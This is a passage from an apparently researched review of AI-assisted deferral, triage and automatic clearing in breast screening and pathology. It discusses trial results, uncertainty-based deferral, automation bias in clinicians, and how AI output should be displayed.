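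Transpara's categories are meant to hold about a tenth of screening examinations each, so a rule that clears categories 1 to 7 mainly sets the workload. The risk of the women just below the cut-off depends on the population and the equipment. This would help explain why the same rule gave such different results for the two kinds of image in AITIC.

The share of women an AI recommends recalling at such a setting can drift, as it did in GEMINI. The cut-offs came from older mammograms at the same site. At the setting used for the extra read, the AI had recommended recalling 13.0% of the women in that older set, but it recommended recalling 14.6% in the live study. The manufacturer had advised recalibrating before the study, but the team didn't have time. De Vries and colleagues suggest that chance or a change in the mammography machine's software could explain the difference.

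Leibig and colleagues describe their system as acting on its own uncertainty, which they measure with the same cancer score. The AI counts as confident whenever that score is close to 0 or 1, so the system has no protection against confident errors. None of these mammography studies tested deferral based on disagreement between several models, a check for unfamiliar images, a trained error predictor or a learned rejector such as CoDoC.

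One kind of deferral in GEMINI didn't depend on risk. The AI rejected 1,260 examinations, about 10% of those it received, because they fell outside its intended use. These examinations had ordinary double reading, and de Vries and colleagues left them out of the results. In a whole screening programme, the savings and the gain in detection would therefore both be about a tenth smaller than the study reports.

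## What has been found in pathology?

In pathology, a doubtful case can go to another test as well as to another reader, the only option in the radiology trials. A pathologist normally examines thin slices of tissue, coloured with standard dyes, under a microscope or on a screen. If these slides leave doubt, the pathologist can order *immunohistochemistry*, an extra stain that uses antibodies to colour cells containing a particular protein. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Prostate Cancer Diagnosis for Reduced Use of Immunohistochemistry* (2025) notes that urological pathologists' guidelines recommend this stain when a prostate biopsy contains a few atypical glands that can't be diagnosed from the ordinary slides.

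Deferral can therefore mean ordering a stain. The threshold formulas still apply, with s and t as the stain's sensitivity and specificity and k as the burden of ordering it, including a delay of up to a day. A second pathologist looks at the same slide as the first, but a stain adds information, so it can correct a mistake that the AI and the pathologist would both make.

Pathology cases also contain many slides, nearly nine on average in the prostate study described below. If an AI wrongly flags 2% of benign slides and its errors are independent, it will flag about 17% of benign cases with nine slides. In a case with cancer, the only sign may be a cluster of cells less than 0.2 mm across on one slide, so a single confident error can make the result for the whole case wrong. Slide colour and sharpness vary between laboratories and scanners, which makes distribution shift common.

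### Lymph nodes and the extra stain

Surgeons treating breast cancer often remove the *sentinel lymph nodes*, the first nodes that fluid from the tumour reaches. If ordinary slides of these nodes show no cancer, Dutch guidelines require extra stains. *Clinical implementation of artificial-intelligence-assisted detection of breast cancer metastases* (van Dooijeweert, Flach and colleagues, 2024) reports the CONFIDENT-B trial, which tested whether AI could reduce the need for these stains. A laboratory in Utrecht alternated every two weeks between AI assistance and normal practice, with 100 specimens in the AI group and 90 in the control group. The AI outlined suspicious cells in red, orange or yellow, from most to least likely to be cancer.

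A pathologist examined every specimen, and the laboratory still stained all those the pathologist judged negative. The AI could therefore avoid a stain only by helping the pathologist find a metastasis on the ordinary slides.

| Size of metastasis | Found without the stain, AI group | Found without the stain, control group |
|---|---|---|
| Isolated tumour cells (up to 0.2 mm) | 3 of 11 | 0 of 7 |
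| Micrometastasis (under 2 mm) | 8 of 10 | 7 of 14 |
| Macrometastasis (2 mm or more) | 4 of 4 | 12 of 13 |
| All | 15 of 25 | 19 of 34 |

Pathologists needed the stain to find 40% of metastases with AI and 44% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But the AI group had, by chance, more of the smallest metastases, which are the hardest to see. After adjustment for size, the risk of needing a stain was 32% lower with AI (95% confidence interval 12% to 65%). The adjustment is sensible, but it relies on a statistical model fitted to only 59 metastases. The estimated saving was only about €3,000 out of €36,000, because most of the money is spent on stains for nodes without cancer.

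To save more, van Dooijeweert and colleagues propose dropping the stain for most specimens that a pathologist using AI judges negative. They would keep it for patients who had drug treatment before surgery, the only ones for whom isolated tumour cells affect further treatment. This deferral rule therefore depends on the stakes. They estimate that the change would save €7,500 to €12,500 per 100 specimens, compared with €1,500 to €3,500 if the laboratory keeps staining every specimen judged negative.

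The safety argument relies on the AI having outlined 23 of the 24 micrometastases in the trial. But the pathologist makes the decision, and pathologists using the AI missed two of ten. One was in burnt tissue and visible only with the stain. The AI had outlined the other in yellow and orange, but the pathologist overlooked it. Slides averaged about seven yellow outlines, nearly all of them false alarms. The manufacturer warns that the colours come from the network's output probabilities and shouldn't be read as confidence in the usual sense.

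The stain found both micrometastases among the 85 specimens that pathologists using AI had judged negative. With about nine stains per specimen at €25 each, staining all 85 cost roughly €19,000, or €9,600 per micrometastasis found. Dropping the stain would make sense only if spending €9,600 elsewhere could prevent more harm than missing a micrometastasis causes. With only two cases, the true cost per micrometastasis could be anywhere from about €3,000 to €80,000, so the trial can't establish whether to drop the stain.

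The effect on pathologists' time is also unclear. In CONFIDENT-B, pathologists spent 3 minutes 41 seconds on a specimen's ordinary slides with AI and 6 minutes 4 seconds without it, but researchers timed only 27 specimens. In a related prostate trial, *Prospective clinical implementation of Paige Prostate Detect*, AI saved €1,700 in stains, while the median time per slide was 139 seconds with AI and 112 seconds without it, a difference that could be due to chance.

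An AI could also order the stain itself, before a pathologist opens the case. *Artificial intelligence for advance requesting of immunohistochemistry in diagnostically uncertain prostate biopsies* (Chatrian, Colling and colleagues, 2021) explored this idea. The pathologist would have the result on first reading, but the laboratory would run some stains that a quick look would have shown to be unnecessary. Many laboratories already go further. Of the 16 Dutch laboratories that answered van Dooijeweert and colleagues' survey, 12 stain every sentinel node before anyone looks at the ordinary slides.

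### Prostate biopsies in three English centres

The Articulate Pro study tested an AI called Paige Prostate at three NHS centres. *An evaluation of artificial intelligence assisted prostate biopsy reporting* (Browning, Colling and colleagues, 2026) covers 1,613 cases, 1,049 of them reported with AI assistance. A pathologist reported every case, and the AI never cleared a slide on its own.

In one phase, the AI acted as a second reader on 386 cases. Pathologists first recorded a diagnosis, ordering any stains they wanted, and only then saw the AI's output. If the two disagreed in ways that might matter, the pathologist had to order a stain or ask a colleague. As a result, pathologists revised 21 cases (5.4%). They changed the diagnosis in two, one from benign to cancer and one from benign to "atypical", a category for tissue that is suspicious but not conclusive. In the other 19, they changed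 the Grade Group, a rating from 1 to 5 of how aggressive a cancer looks. Panels of specialists judged that five of the 21 changes could have affected treatment.

Finding those five changes that might affect treatment took 158 reviews, or about 32 per change. Disagreements triggered 142 of the reviews, and pathologists chose to do the other 16.

The individual results suggest that the AI was more useful for choosing cases to review than for grading them. In 10 of the 19 grade changes, the final grade matched neither the pathologist's first grade nor the AI's. In two of these, the pathologist first assigned grade 3, the AI assigned 4, and the final grade was 2. The AI acted as a rejector, though perhaps not a very selective one. Pathologists often disagree about grades, so some grades would probably have changed in any set of cases sent to a second pathologist. Reviewing a random sample of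 the cases where the AI and the pathologist agreed would have shown how much the AI's selection added.

A smaller Dutch study, *Influence of artificial intelligence assistance on Gleason grading*, found that pathologists' grades with and without the same AI differed for 16.5% of biopsy entries with tumour, compared with about 6% of cancer cases in Articulate Pro. The Dutch study used the pathologist's unassisted grade as its reference standard, so it can't show whether the changes were improvements.

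It is also unclear whether the cancer credited to Articulate Pro's second read would have been missed without AI. The pathologist had already noticed the suspicious spot and considered a stain, but expected the AI to flag it. Without AI, the pathologist might have ordered the stain anyway.

In the final phase, pathologists could consult the AI from the start. The share of cases with extra stains was lower at all three sites than in the first phase, which had no AI.

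| Site | Cases with extra stains, no AI | Cases with extra stains, AI available |
|---|---|---|
| A | 38.9% | 24.1% |
| B | 25.7% | 14.0% |
| C | 40.0% | 20.7% |

The fall remained after adjustment for the mix of diagnoses. Other changes in practice may have contributed, since this was a before-and-after comparison, but the consistency across sites makes the result fairly convincing. To show that the omitted stains were unnecessary, the laboratory would have had to stain some of those cases anyway, as Utrecht did with its negative nodes. Average turnaround fell by 30 hours at one site and didn't clearly change at the other two.

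Browning and colleagues' figures also show what might have happened if the AI had cleared cases automatically. In the second-read phase, the AI classified 54 of the 386 cases as negative. In the final reports, nine of these were atypical and two were cancer, so about one in five was not benign. In the final phase, it classified 120 of 604 cases as negative, of which six were atypical and none was cancer. This better result is less reliable because pathologists had seen the AI's output before deciding. If one of them had overlooked a cancer because of that output, the study would have counted the AI as right.

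Clearing negative cases would have saved little work anyway. The AI called only 14% to 20% of cases negative, because about three-quarters of the men had cancer. A clearing rule can save far more work in breast screening, where cancer is rare.

### Stomach biopsies in Wales

Aslam, Phillips and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence-Based Triage and Diagnostic Support for Gastric Biopsies*, evaluated an AI made by Ibex, which employs several of them. They ran it on 848 consecutive cases from three Welsh health boards after pathologists had reported each one, so no slide went unread and the AI didn't affect the reading order. The researchers then worked out what would have happened if the AI had changed the order.

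Unlike many of the mammography studies, this one set its thresholds using local cases. The researchers used 150 other biopsies from the health boards to choose an alert threshold for each type of lesion, favouring sensitivity, and then kept the thresholds fixed.

Clinicians had marked 57% of the 848 cases as urgent, including 34 of the 40 cancers. The AI would have prioritised about 22% of cases, including all 40 cancers. The six cancers that clinicians had not marked as urgent were in the routine queue, where the median wait for a report was 14 to 26 working days, depending on the health board. Moving them to the front could have brought treatment forward by weeks. This triage is also much safer than clearing cases, because a pathologist still reads any case the AI wrongly ranks low, though later.

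The AI also found eight lesions that the original reports had missed. One was a cancer reported as a benign ulcer, and the other seven were intestinal metaplasia, a change in the stomach lining that can precede cancer. The AI missed 5 of the 98 known cases of metaplasia, so its sensitivity was 95%, compared with 93% for the original reports.

Both figures are probably too high. Experts re-examined a case only if the AI and the first report disagreed, so a lesion that both had missed counted as normal. The expected number of such metaplasia cases is less than one if the misses were independent, but it could be higher because a tiny patch that is hard for a pathologist to see may also be hard for the AI. The experts also knew the AI's result.

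About 660 cases had no alert. None had a known cancer, and three had another significant lesion. This is limited evidence for clearing such cases, because finding no cancers in 660 cases is compatible with a true rate of up to 0.45%. The stomach may also be unhealthy even when there is no alert. A pathologist would report inflammation or infection with *Helicobacter pylori*, a treatable bacterium. The AI highlighted some of these findings, but Aslam and colleagues didn't measure how reliably it did so.

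### Uncertainty scores for slides

None of these prospective studies used a measure of the AI's uncertainty to decide which cases needed a person. The studies that did so used stored slides. Olsson, Kartasalo and colleagues (2022) gave an early demonstration in *Estimating diagnostic uncertainty in artificial intelligence assisted pathology using conformal prediction*, using prostate biopsies from a Swedish screening trial. Their system accepted an answer only if it could rule out the alternative at 99.9% confidence. They calibrated it separately on cancers and benign biopsies, so it couldn't meet its target by calling everything benign.

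| Test set | Errors, AI alone | Errors, with deferral | Share deferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| 794 biopsies, same laboratory and scanners | 14 | 1 | 22% |
| 179 biopsies with unusual tissue | 44 | 3 | 80% |

The first result is impressive, but the calibration set, with 366 cancers, is too small to guarantee the 99.9%. The formula given earlier would require the 367th smallest of 366 values, which doesn't exist. The strictest error limit that 366 cancers can support is about 1 in 367, or 0.27%. In the test, the system called 1 of 354 cancers benign (0.28%), which is closer to that limit than to the 0.1% it was set to.

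On the unusual tissue, the system was safe mainly because it handed so many cases to clinicians. The set included 108 benign biopsies that resemble cancer, and the system didn't clear any of them. All the cases it confidently got right were cancers.

The savings also shrink when the system has to clear all of a patient's biopsies. It cleared 72% of ordinary benign biopsies. If a man had eight benign biopsies and the system decided on each one independently, it would clear all eight only 7% of the time. Difficult biopsies probably cluster in the same men, so the real figure would be higher, but a pathologist would still have to open many benign cases.

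Grading was much harder than detecting cancer. At 80% confidence, the system gave a single correct grade for only 37% of cancers and several possible grades for 43%. Not all cancers with several possible grades need a pathologist's decision, though. In Articulate Pro, a disagreement between Grade Groups 4 and 5 didn't trigger a review because it rarely affects treatment. A grading system could likewise defer only when the possible grades would lead to different treatments.

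Olsson and colleagues' error limits failed when the slides came from a different scanner or laboratory. A statistical test needed only 10 to 49 slides to detect the change, but detecting it doesn't correct the threshold. The system in *Implementing Trust in Non-Small Cell Lung Cancer Diagnosis* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two types of lung cancer and rejects slides unlike its training data before classifying the rest. Without this check, models often assigned one of the two types to slides of other cancers. On lung cancer slides, conformal prediction at 95% confidence deferred about 15 patients and cut wrong diagnoses from 14 to fewer than 4.

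DICE, a more recent system presented in *Uncertainty Estimation in Pathology Foundation Models via Deep Mutual Learning* (Tchokponhoue, Idri and colleagues, 2026), uses disagreement between five *foundation models*, large networks trained on huge collections of unlabelled slides. A small classifier on top of each model assigns a probability to each diagnosis, and DICE averages the five sets of probabilities. It measures uncertainty by the entropy of the average, which is highest when the probabilities are spread evenly across the diagnoses.

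To set each method's deferral threshold, the study tested deferring between 5% and 50% of the validation slides, in steps of one percentage point. It kept the threshold with the best F1, a score that combines sensitivity with the share of positive answers that are right, on the remaining slides and applied it unchanged to the test slides. On prostate slides, DICE had the highest F1 after deferral of the methods compared, and deferral raised its F1 more on the test slides than on the validation slides. On lymph-node slides from the CAMELYON17 collection, only the two versions of DICE still gained from deferral on the test slides. The other methods' thresholds had worked on the validation slides but transferred poorly.

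Each round of validation on CAMELYON17 used only about 150 slides, so the best of the 46 thresholds may owe a lot to luck. F1 also doesn't account for a pathologist's time, so the procedure would defer half the slides rather than a tenth for a tiny improvement in F1 on the rest. A hospital could use the same search, but should minimise expected cost instead of maximising F1.

The test slides came from the same collections as the validation slides, so this didn't test performance at a new laboratory. Tchokponhoue and colleagues did train DICE on an older lymph-node collection and test it on CAMELYON17. Uncertainty still ranked errors fairly well, with the better version reaching the equivalent of an AUROC of 0.83. But they didn't carry a threshold from one collection to the other, as a hospital would if it bought a system with a threshold set by the manufacturer.

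DICE also trains its five classifiers to agree with one another, which could hide errors they share. According to the paper, too much agreement may harm the uncertainty estimate. On CAMELYON17, the version with an extra agreement term was less accurate than the version without it.

### Signing out benign biopsies unread

No published trial appears to have let an AI sign out benign biopsies without a pathologist reading them. *The Rise of AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, a review of AI in pathology, treats a workflow without pathologists as hypothetical.

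One legal obstacle is that pathologists are responsible for their reports and can't delegate that responsibility to an AI, according to *Artificial intelligence in pathology*. A biopsy also often settles whether a patient has cancer, so a wrong "benign" result can end an investigation prompted by a scan or blood test.

Good cancer detection isn't enough either. *Retrospective Validation of a Resource-Aware Assistive AI Tool* tested a prostate system that missed no tumours in slides from outside its training data, yet the paper rules out autonomous use, citing false alarms, grades that were too high, mistakes caused by flaws in the slides, and features of cancer that the system can't report. Most of these are reasons not to let the system diagnose cancer alone. They are weaker reasons not to let it clear only the most clearly benign cases, where the main question is how many cancers it would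 miss in a much larger sample.

Biopsies of the duodenum, the first part of the small intestine, may be a better place to start than prostate biopsies. *Duodenal Biopsy Audit* estimates that a system able to recognise normal tissue and coeliac disease could diagnose around 80% of these biopsies automatically. The audit counted how often each diagnosis occurs and didn't test an AI. The obstacles it lists include cost, regulatory approval, and the question of whether the developer or the hospital would be responsible for a mistake.

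## How do clinicians act on what the AI passes on, and on what it says?

The threshold formulas treat the reader's sensitivity s and specificity t as fixed. But a radiologist who can see the AI's opinion may search the image differently, and one who reads only deferred cases sees a different mix of women. If s or t changes once the system is in use, a threshold based on past records can be wrong even when the model's probabilities are accurate.

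### When the advice is wrong

*Automation bias* is the tendency to follow a machine's suggestion despite contrary evidence, or without looking for any. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested category, supposedly from an AI. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

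| Radiologists | Rated correctly, right suggestion | Rated correctly, wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Radiologists at every level were susceptible, but these figures don't estimate the harm in a clinic. Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review of AI and clinical reasoning, that the tool was simulated and no patient depended on the answers. The suggestions were also wrong far more often than those of products in use. If inexperienced radiologists behaved the same way at both error rates, they would rate about 62% of mammograms correctly with 30% of suggestions wrong, and 77% with 5% wrong. Their behaviour might change, though, because people have more reason to trust a tool that rarely errs, so each error could mislead more of them.

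The table also compares radiologists' ratings after right and wrong AI suggestions, but not their ratings with and without AI, so it can't show how many of the 12 mammograms they would have rated correctly on their own.

A smaller experiment with a commercial product, described in AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, does make that comparison. Ten readers interpreted 60 mammograms without AI, then again with it six weeks later, while cameras tracked their eyes. On the 14 cancers the AI had missed, their median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. They also fixed their gaze on these images slightly less often, down from 0.47 to 0.44 times a second.

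The AI's false alarms did no such damage. Readers' specificity rose from 21% to 39% on 14 healthy women's mammograms that the AI had wrongly marked. Each mark came with a suspicion score, and a low score may have reassured readers who would otherwise have recalled the woman.

A missing mark is the more important problem for deferral, because women just above the clearing threshold have low scores and few marks. If the reader's sensitivity for these women fell in the same proportion as in the experiment, from 0.8 to 0.44, the lower threshold in the mammography example would rise from 0.10% to 0.18%. More women would then be cleared because the display had made the readers worse. Hiding the marks would be a better solution, because it would restore the readers' sensitivity.

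Wrong advice can also mislead clinicians when they think it comes from a person. Sánchez cites an experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced doctors' accuracy by a similar amount whether it was attributed to an AI or to a human expert.

### Gains and losses in pathology

Advice can help people overall even if it misleads them when it is wrong. In *Impact of a deep learning assistant on the histopathologic classification* (Kiani, Uyumazturk and colleagues, 2020), 11 pathologists distinguished two types of liver cancer on 80 slides, with and without an AI. Compared with working unaided, their odds of a correct diagnosis with the AI were 4.3 times as high when it was right and about a quarter as high when it was wrong.

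For a pathologist who is right 90% of the time alone, those odds mean being right 97% of the time with right advice and 69% with wrong advice. Wrong advice therefore lowers accuracy nearly three times as much as right advice raises it. If the pathologist alone does equally well on the cases the AI gets right and the cases it gets wrong, the AI has to be right at least 73% of the time for its advice to help overall. This AI was right 84% of the time, and the pathologists' accuracy rose from 89.8% to 91.4%, a difference that could be due to chance.

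A system that defers when its confidence is low hands clinicians the cases it most often gets wrong. An AI that is right on 84% of all cases could easily be right on fewer than 73% of those, so showing its answer could do harm on deferred cases even if it helps on average.

Bellahsen-Harrar, Lubrano and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology*, provide evidence of this from individual slides. Eight French pathologists examined 115 larynx biopsies with and without an AI. The AI classified each slide as normal, low-grade or high-grade dysplasia (abnormal tissue that may become cancer), or invasive carcinoma. It showed its confidence as a percentage and as "high" or "low".

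The pathologists missed carcinoma in 35 of 312 readings with AI, compared with about 54 without it. The AI was also wrong in 19 of the 35. Those 19 readings came from six slides, and the AI's confidence was low on all six. In five of those readings, the pathologist had recognised the carcinoma without AI. The less experienced pathologists accepted AI diagnoses as mild as low-grade dysplasia or normal tissue, even though they were labelled "low confidence".

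The AI therefore prevented many more misses than it caused, and its confidence score could help avoid some of those it caused. On high-confidence slides, AI help raised agreement with the experts' diagnosis from 0.73 to 0.81, on a scale where 1 is perfect. On low-confidence slides, it brought no measurable benefit, with agreement at 0.52 without help and 0.53 with it. Bellahsen-Harrar and colleagues suggest a pop-up alert for such cases, but hiding the prediction would be safer because it wouldn't depend on the pathologist heeding a warning.

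Decisions can also get worse even when average accuracy improves. In *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*, Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues (2024) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI. Their average error fell from about 14 percentage points to 12. But some genetic tests need at least 25% tumour cells, so it often matters whether an estimate reaches that threshold. After seeing the AI's estimates, the experts moved 29 answers from the wrong side of 25% to the right side, and 38 from the right side to the wrong side.

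Rosbach and colleagues report a 7% rate of automation bias, which is those 38 changes as a share of all 560 readings with AI. The risk when the AI is wrong must be higher, since the 560 include readings where it was right. But some of the 38 changes may be ordinary inconsistency. A person who estimates 27% one day may estimate 23% two weeks later without any advice. The experiment had no second round without AI to measure how often that happens.

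Half of the readings had a 10-second countdown. With and without the countdown, 19 correct answers became wrong, but the average error in those cases was 28 points with the countdown and 19 points without it. The difference is uncertain with so few cases, though experts also moved closer to the AI's estimates across all the images when they were short of time.

A later analysis of the same experiment, *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), found that experts gave the AI's figure almost as much weight as their own when making their final estimates. The paper calls this anchoring, but averaging two independent estimates of similar quality is usually sensible. Averaging becomes a problem when one estimate is much worse and the expert can't tell.

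### Experience, training and persuasive reasons

Experience helps clinicians catch an AI's errors more when the errors are easier to spot. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues, 2026), 20 radiology residents decided what to do about 15 invented patients, using written findings and an AI's estimate of cancer risk but no images. When the estimate was wrong, the accuracy of early-stage residents fell from 77.3% to 45.3%, while that of advanced residents barely changed, from 90.7% to 89.3%. The wrong estimates were off by at least 33 percentage points and contradicted the written findings, so someone who could interpret the findings could notice the conflict. With a missed tumour on a mammogram there is no such conflict to notice, which may be why even very experienced radiologists did badly in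 Dratsch and colleagues' experiment.

Doctors trained to evaluate AI output can still be misled by its errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all taken a 20-hour course that included critical evaluation of AI output. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT-4o. About 70% did so, according to NEJM Clinician. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted serious errors in the advice on three cases. Those doctors scored 73.3%, compared with 84.9% for the others, a difference of 14 percentage points after adjustment. If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, scores on those cases fell by about 28 points. The trial can't show whether the course helped, because every participant had taken it.

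Language models also give reasons, which can make a wrong answer more convincing. AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* describes a study, published in *Radiology* in August 2026, in which ten readers diagnosed 100 chest-imaging cases with a language model's suggestions. Better rationales made readers less likely to reject a right suggestion but multiplied the odds of accepting a wrong one by 1.71. Greater expertise roughly halved those odds. In one case, the model misdiagnosed a chest-wall tumour as a synovial sarcoma with a persuasive rationale, and four of five readers accepted the diagnosis.

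The stronger model in that study, GPT-5, was right 76% of the time, but it worked from a radiologist's written description of each image. GPT-4o, which received the images themselves, was right 27% of the time. Both the model and the input differed, so the comparison doesn't show which mattered more, but a language model's good advice may depend on an expert having already read the image and described it.

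Clinicians also defer more to the AI when they see its answer before forming their own. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes a dermatology study of nearly 800 people, from members of the public to primary care doctors. Wrong advice with an explanation lowered the public's accuracy by about 21%. The doctors' accuracy held steady, but they too deferred more when the AI's explanation came first.

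### Good advice that clinicians ignore

The reverse order also has a drawback, because people tend to stick to an answer they have already given. In *Calibrating Reliance*, Cabitza, Campagner and Tontini (2026) ran simulations with over 300 medical professionals, who gave a diagnosis before seeing the AI's. The advice raised accuracy by only two percentage points, and ignoring good advice was more common than following bad advice.

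A trial that Sánchez reviews found the same with language models. Doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on difficult written cases, doctors without it scored 74%, and GPT-4 alone scored 92%. A 2025 review of 52 clinical studies, cited in Medical Economics, found that teams of doctors and AI did no better than whichever of the two was better alone.

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues looked for the cause in a much larger experiment. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 227 professional radiologists estimated the probability of abnormalities on chest X-rays, with or without an AI's probabilities and with or without the patient's clinical history. The AI ranked cases more accurately than 78% of the radiologists. Its AUROC was 0.85, and an ideal combination of its estimates with the radiologists' would have reached 0.88.

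When the radiologists saw the AI's probabilities, they moved their own estimates closer to the AI's, but their accuracy didn't improve on average. It improved when the AI was confident that an abnormality was absent and fell when the AI was uncertain. Seeing the clinical history, which the AI didn't have, reduced the radiologists' average error by 4%.

Agarwal and colleagues explain this with a model of how people update a probability. In a simplified form,

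**log(final odds) = log(own odds) + b × log(strength of the AI's evidence)**

where b is the weight the radiologist gives the AI, and 1 is the right weight. They found that radiologists gave the AI too little weight and also treated its output as independent of what they had seen themselves.

Suppose a radiologist notices a faint shadow and puts the chance of disease at 20%, which is odds of 0.25. By itself, the AI's output is three times as likely in a patient with the disease as in one without it. But much of that output depends on the same shadow, so for someone who has already seen the shadow, the output is only 1.2 times as likely. The correct odds are 0.25 × 1.2 = 0.30, a probability of 23%. A radiologist who treats the AI as independent gets odds of 0.25 × 3 = 0.75, a probability of 43%, by giving it full weight, and a probability of 30% by giving it half weight.

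In this example the two mistakes partly cancel out, so teaching the radiologist to trust the AI more, without also explaining the overlap, would make the estimate less accurate. Agarwal and colleagues show that ignoring the overlap can make the AI's advice harmful, whereas giving the AI too little weight can't do so by itself.

They conclude that most cases should go either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who doesn't see its output. If radiologists correctly combined the AI's output with their own reading, many more cases would go to radiologists with AI help. The recommendation comes from calculations on the experiment's data, not from a trial of the workflow. The main results cover two broad types of abnormality, and the reference standard is the combined opinion of five specialists, because most chest conditions have no definitive test.

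Sun and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion with their rejector, which succeeded because it added AI-guided reading as a third option. The two results may be compatible, because AI help could be useful for some findings and harmful for others. But the size of the gain from guided reading is doubtful, so Agarwal and colleagues' advice is the safer default until a hospital has tested it on its own cases.

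### What a deferred case should show

A hospital has to decide whether to tell the clinician that the AI deferred a case, and whether to show what the AI would have answered. Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) tested these choices separately in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*. They asked 198 members of the public whether photographs from automatic wildlife cameras contained an animal. Each person judged 80 photographs that an AI had deferred, 20 under each of four conditions. The accuracies in the right-hand column are calculated from the averages they report.

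| | AI's prediction hidden | AI's prediction shown |
|---|---|---|
| Told that the AI deferred | 61.9% | about 59% |
| Not told | 58.4% | about 56% |

Telling people that the AI had deferred helped, perhaps because they concentrated harder on images they knew to be difficult. Showing them the AI's prediction hurt their performance, raising accuracy by 5.1 points when the AI was right but lowering it by 8.7 when the AI was wrong. People already tended to agree with the AI on the photographs it got right, so seeing its prediction could help them little on those and was more likely to mislead them on the others.

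The size of that harm depends on how the researchers chose the photographs. They selected deferred photographs so that the AI was right on exactly half, but it was right on 57.7% of all the photographs it deferred. At that rate, showing its prediction to people who don't know it deferred would lower their accuracy by 0.7 points instead of 1.8. If the AI were right on more than about 63% of deferred photographs, showing the prediction would raise their accuracy. The AI was right on 97.8% of the photographs it didn't defer.

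Bondi and colleagues doubt that their results will carry over to other tasks or to experts. Of the two results, the benefit of the deferral message is less certain to hold in hospitals. Their participants saw the message on half of the photographs, so it distinguished those from the rest. If a radiologist sees only deferred cases, every case carries the same message, and it may soon stop having any effect.

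*Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) describes a mammography display, presented in late 2026, that applies a similar idea. The display has three zones. Two mark the AI's positive or negative prediction as reliable, and the third marks cases where radiologists are advised to rely on their own judgment. Sensitivity was 95% with this display, 73.3% with standard AI and 61.7% without AI.

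These differences are large, but the evidence is early. Without AI, only 66.4% of the women called normal were healthy. Together with the sensitivity of 61.7%, that implies that roughly half of the mammograms showed cancer, compared with fewer than 1 in 100 in screening. AUROC didn't differ significantly between the displays, so the new display may have worked mainly by making radiologists more willing to call a mammogram abnormal. That should lower specificity. The study found no significant change, but it may have been too small to detect one. Manisha Bahl, one of the researchers, says that larger studies are needed.

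The three-zone display and the approach of Agarwal and colleagues differ on who should decide when the AI is confident, but in both, the radiologist should judge without relying on the AI when it is uncertain. The results from the French biopsies and the wildlife photographs also support this. A system that defers because it is uncertain should therefore hide its prediction.

Automatic clearing is different, because the deferred women include those the AI rates most likely to have cancer. Hiding its results for them would lose useful information, such as the warnings that helped radiologists find cancers in PRAIM. A sensible display would mark suspicious areas on the highest-scoring mammograms and show no marks or score for those with middling scores. But readers would soon learn what the absence of marks means, and it could still reassure them. Programmes should tell readers that an unmarked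 mammogram is one the AI could not classify confidently.

When the AI's opinion could help or mislead, the system can ask for the radiologist's answer before showing its own. Articulate Pro's second read worked this way. It also required a review of important disagreements, so a pathologist couldn't simply ignore the AI, which addresses the weakness that Cabitza and colleagues found. However, each disagreement then needs a second look.

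The clinical history deserves more space on the screen than it usually gets in discussions of AI displays. It was the only addition that improved the average radiologist's performance in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment, and it gives radiologists information that the AI lacks.

### A list with fewer normal cases

When the AI clears examinations it judges normal, cancer becomes more common among those left for readers, even if the display shows nothing about the AI. Suppose 70 of 10,000 women have cancer, and the AI clears 6,000 women, missing one cancer. Of the 4,000 women left, 69 have cancer, so prevalence on the readers' list rises from 0.7% to 1.7%.

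The table shows what happens if readers make the same decision about each woman as before. It uses the example's sensitivity of 0.8 and specificity of 0.97 for the full list, and assumes that readers would have recalled 1.2% of the cleared women, the rate in PRAIM for mammograms that the AI tagged as normal.

| | Everyone read | Only deferred women read |
|---|---|---|
| Women read | 10,000 | 4,000 |
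| Cancers found | 56 | 55 |
| Healthy women recalled | 298 | about 228 |
| Recall rate among women read | 3.5% | 7.1% |
| Specificity among women read | 97% | 94% |

The recall rate on the readers' list doubles even though nobody has changed a decision. Radiologists who are used to recalling 3% or 4% of women, or who work to a target, may conclude that they are recalling too many. To get back to 3.5%, they would have to halve their recalls, and some of the women they no longer recalled would have cancer. A programme can reduce this pressure by calculating the recall rate over all the women screened, which gives 2.8% here.

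A radiologist who knows that the AI has removed the plainly normal cases may instead become more suspicious of those that remain. The rise in prevalence multiplies the average odds of cancer by 2.5. If the radiologist applied that increase to a faint finding they would once have given a 3.4% chance of being cancer, their estimate would rise to about 8%.

That adjustment is usually too large, because a woman's risk doesn't rise when other women leave the list. The radiologist has learned only that the AI didn't clear her, and the AI's reasons may be visible in the image the radiologist is already reading. Agarwal and colleagues found the same double counting. AITIC's higher recall rate would fit such a shift, but its radiologists also saw the AI's marks, so the trial can't separate the two causes.

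Reading experiments are a poor guide to how large either effect is, because they include far too many cancers. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) studied the influence of high prevalence and AI with a set in which half the women had cancer. A radiologist who expects cancer in every second mammogram may well search differently from one who expects it in 1 of 58. The best evidence would come from a programme that compared the same radiologists' decisions on similar women before and after clearing began.

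### Losing skill

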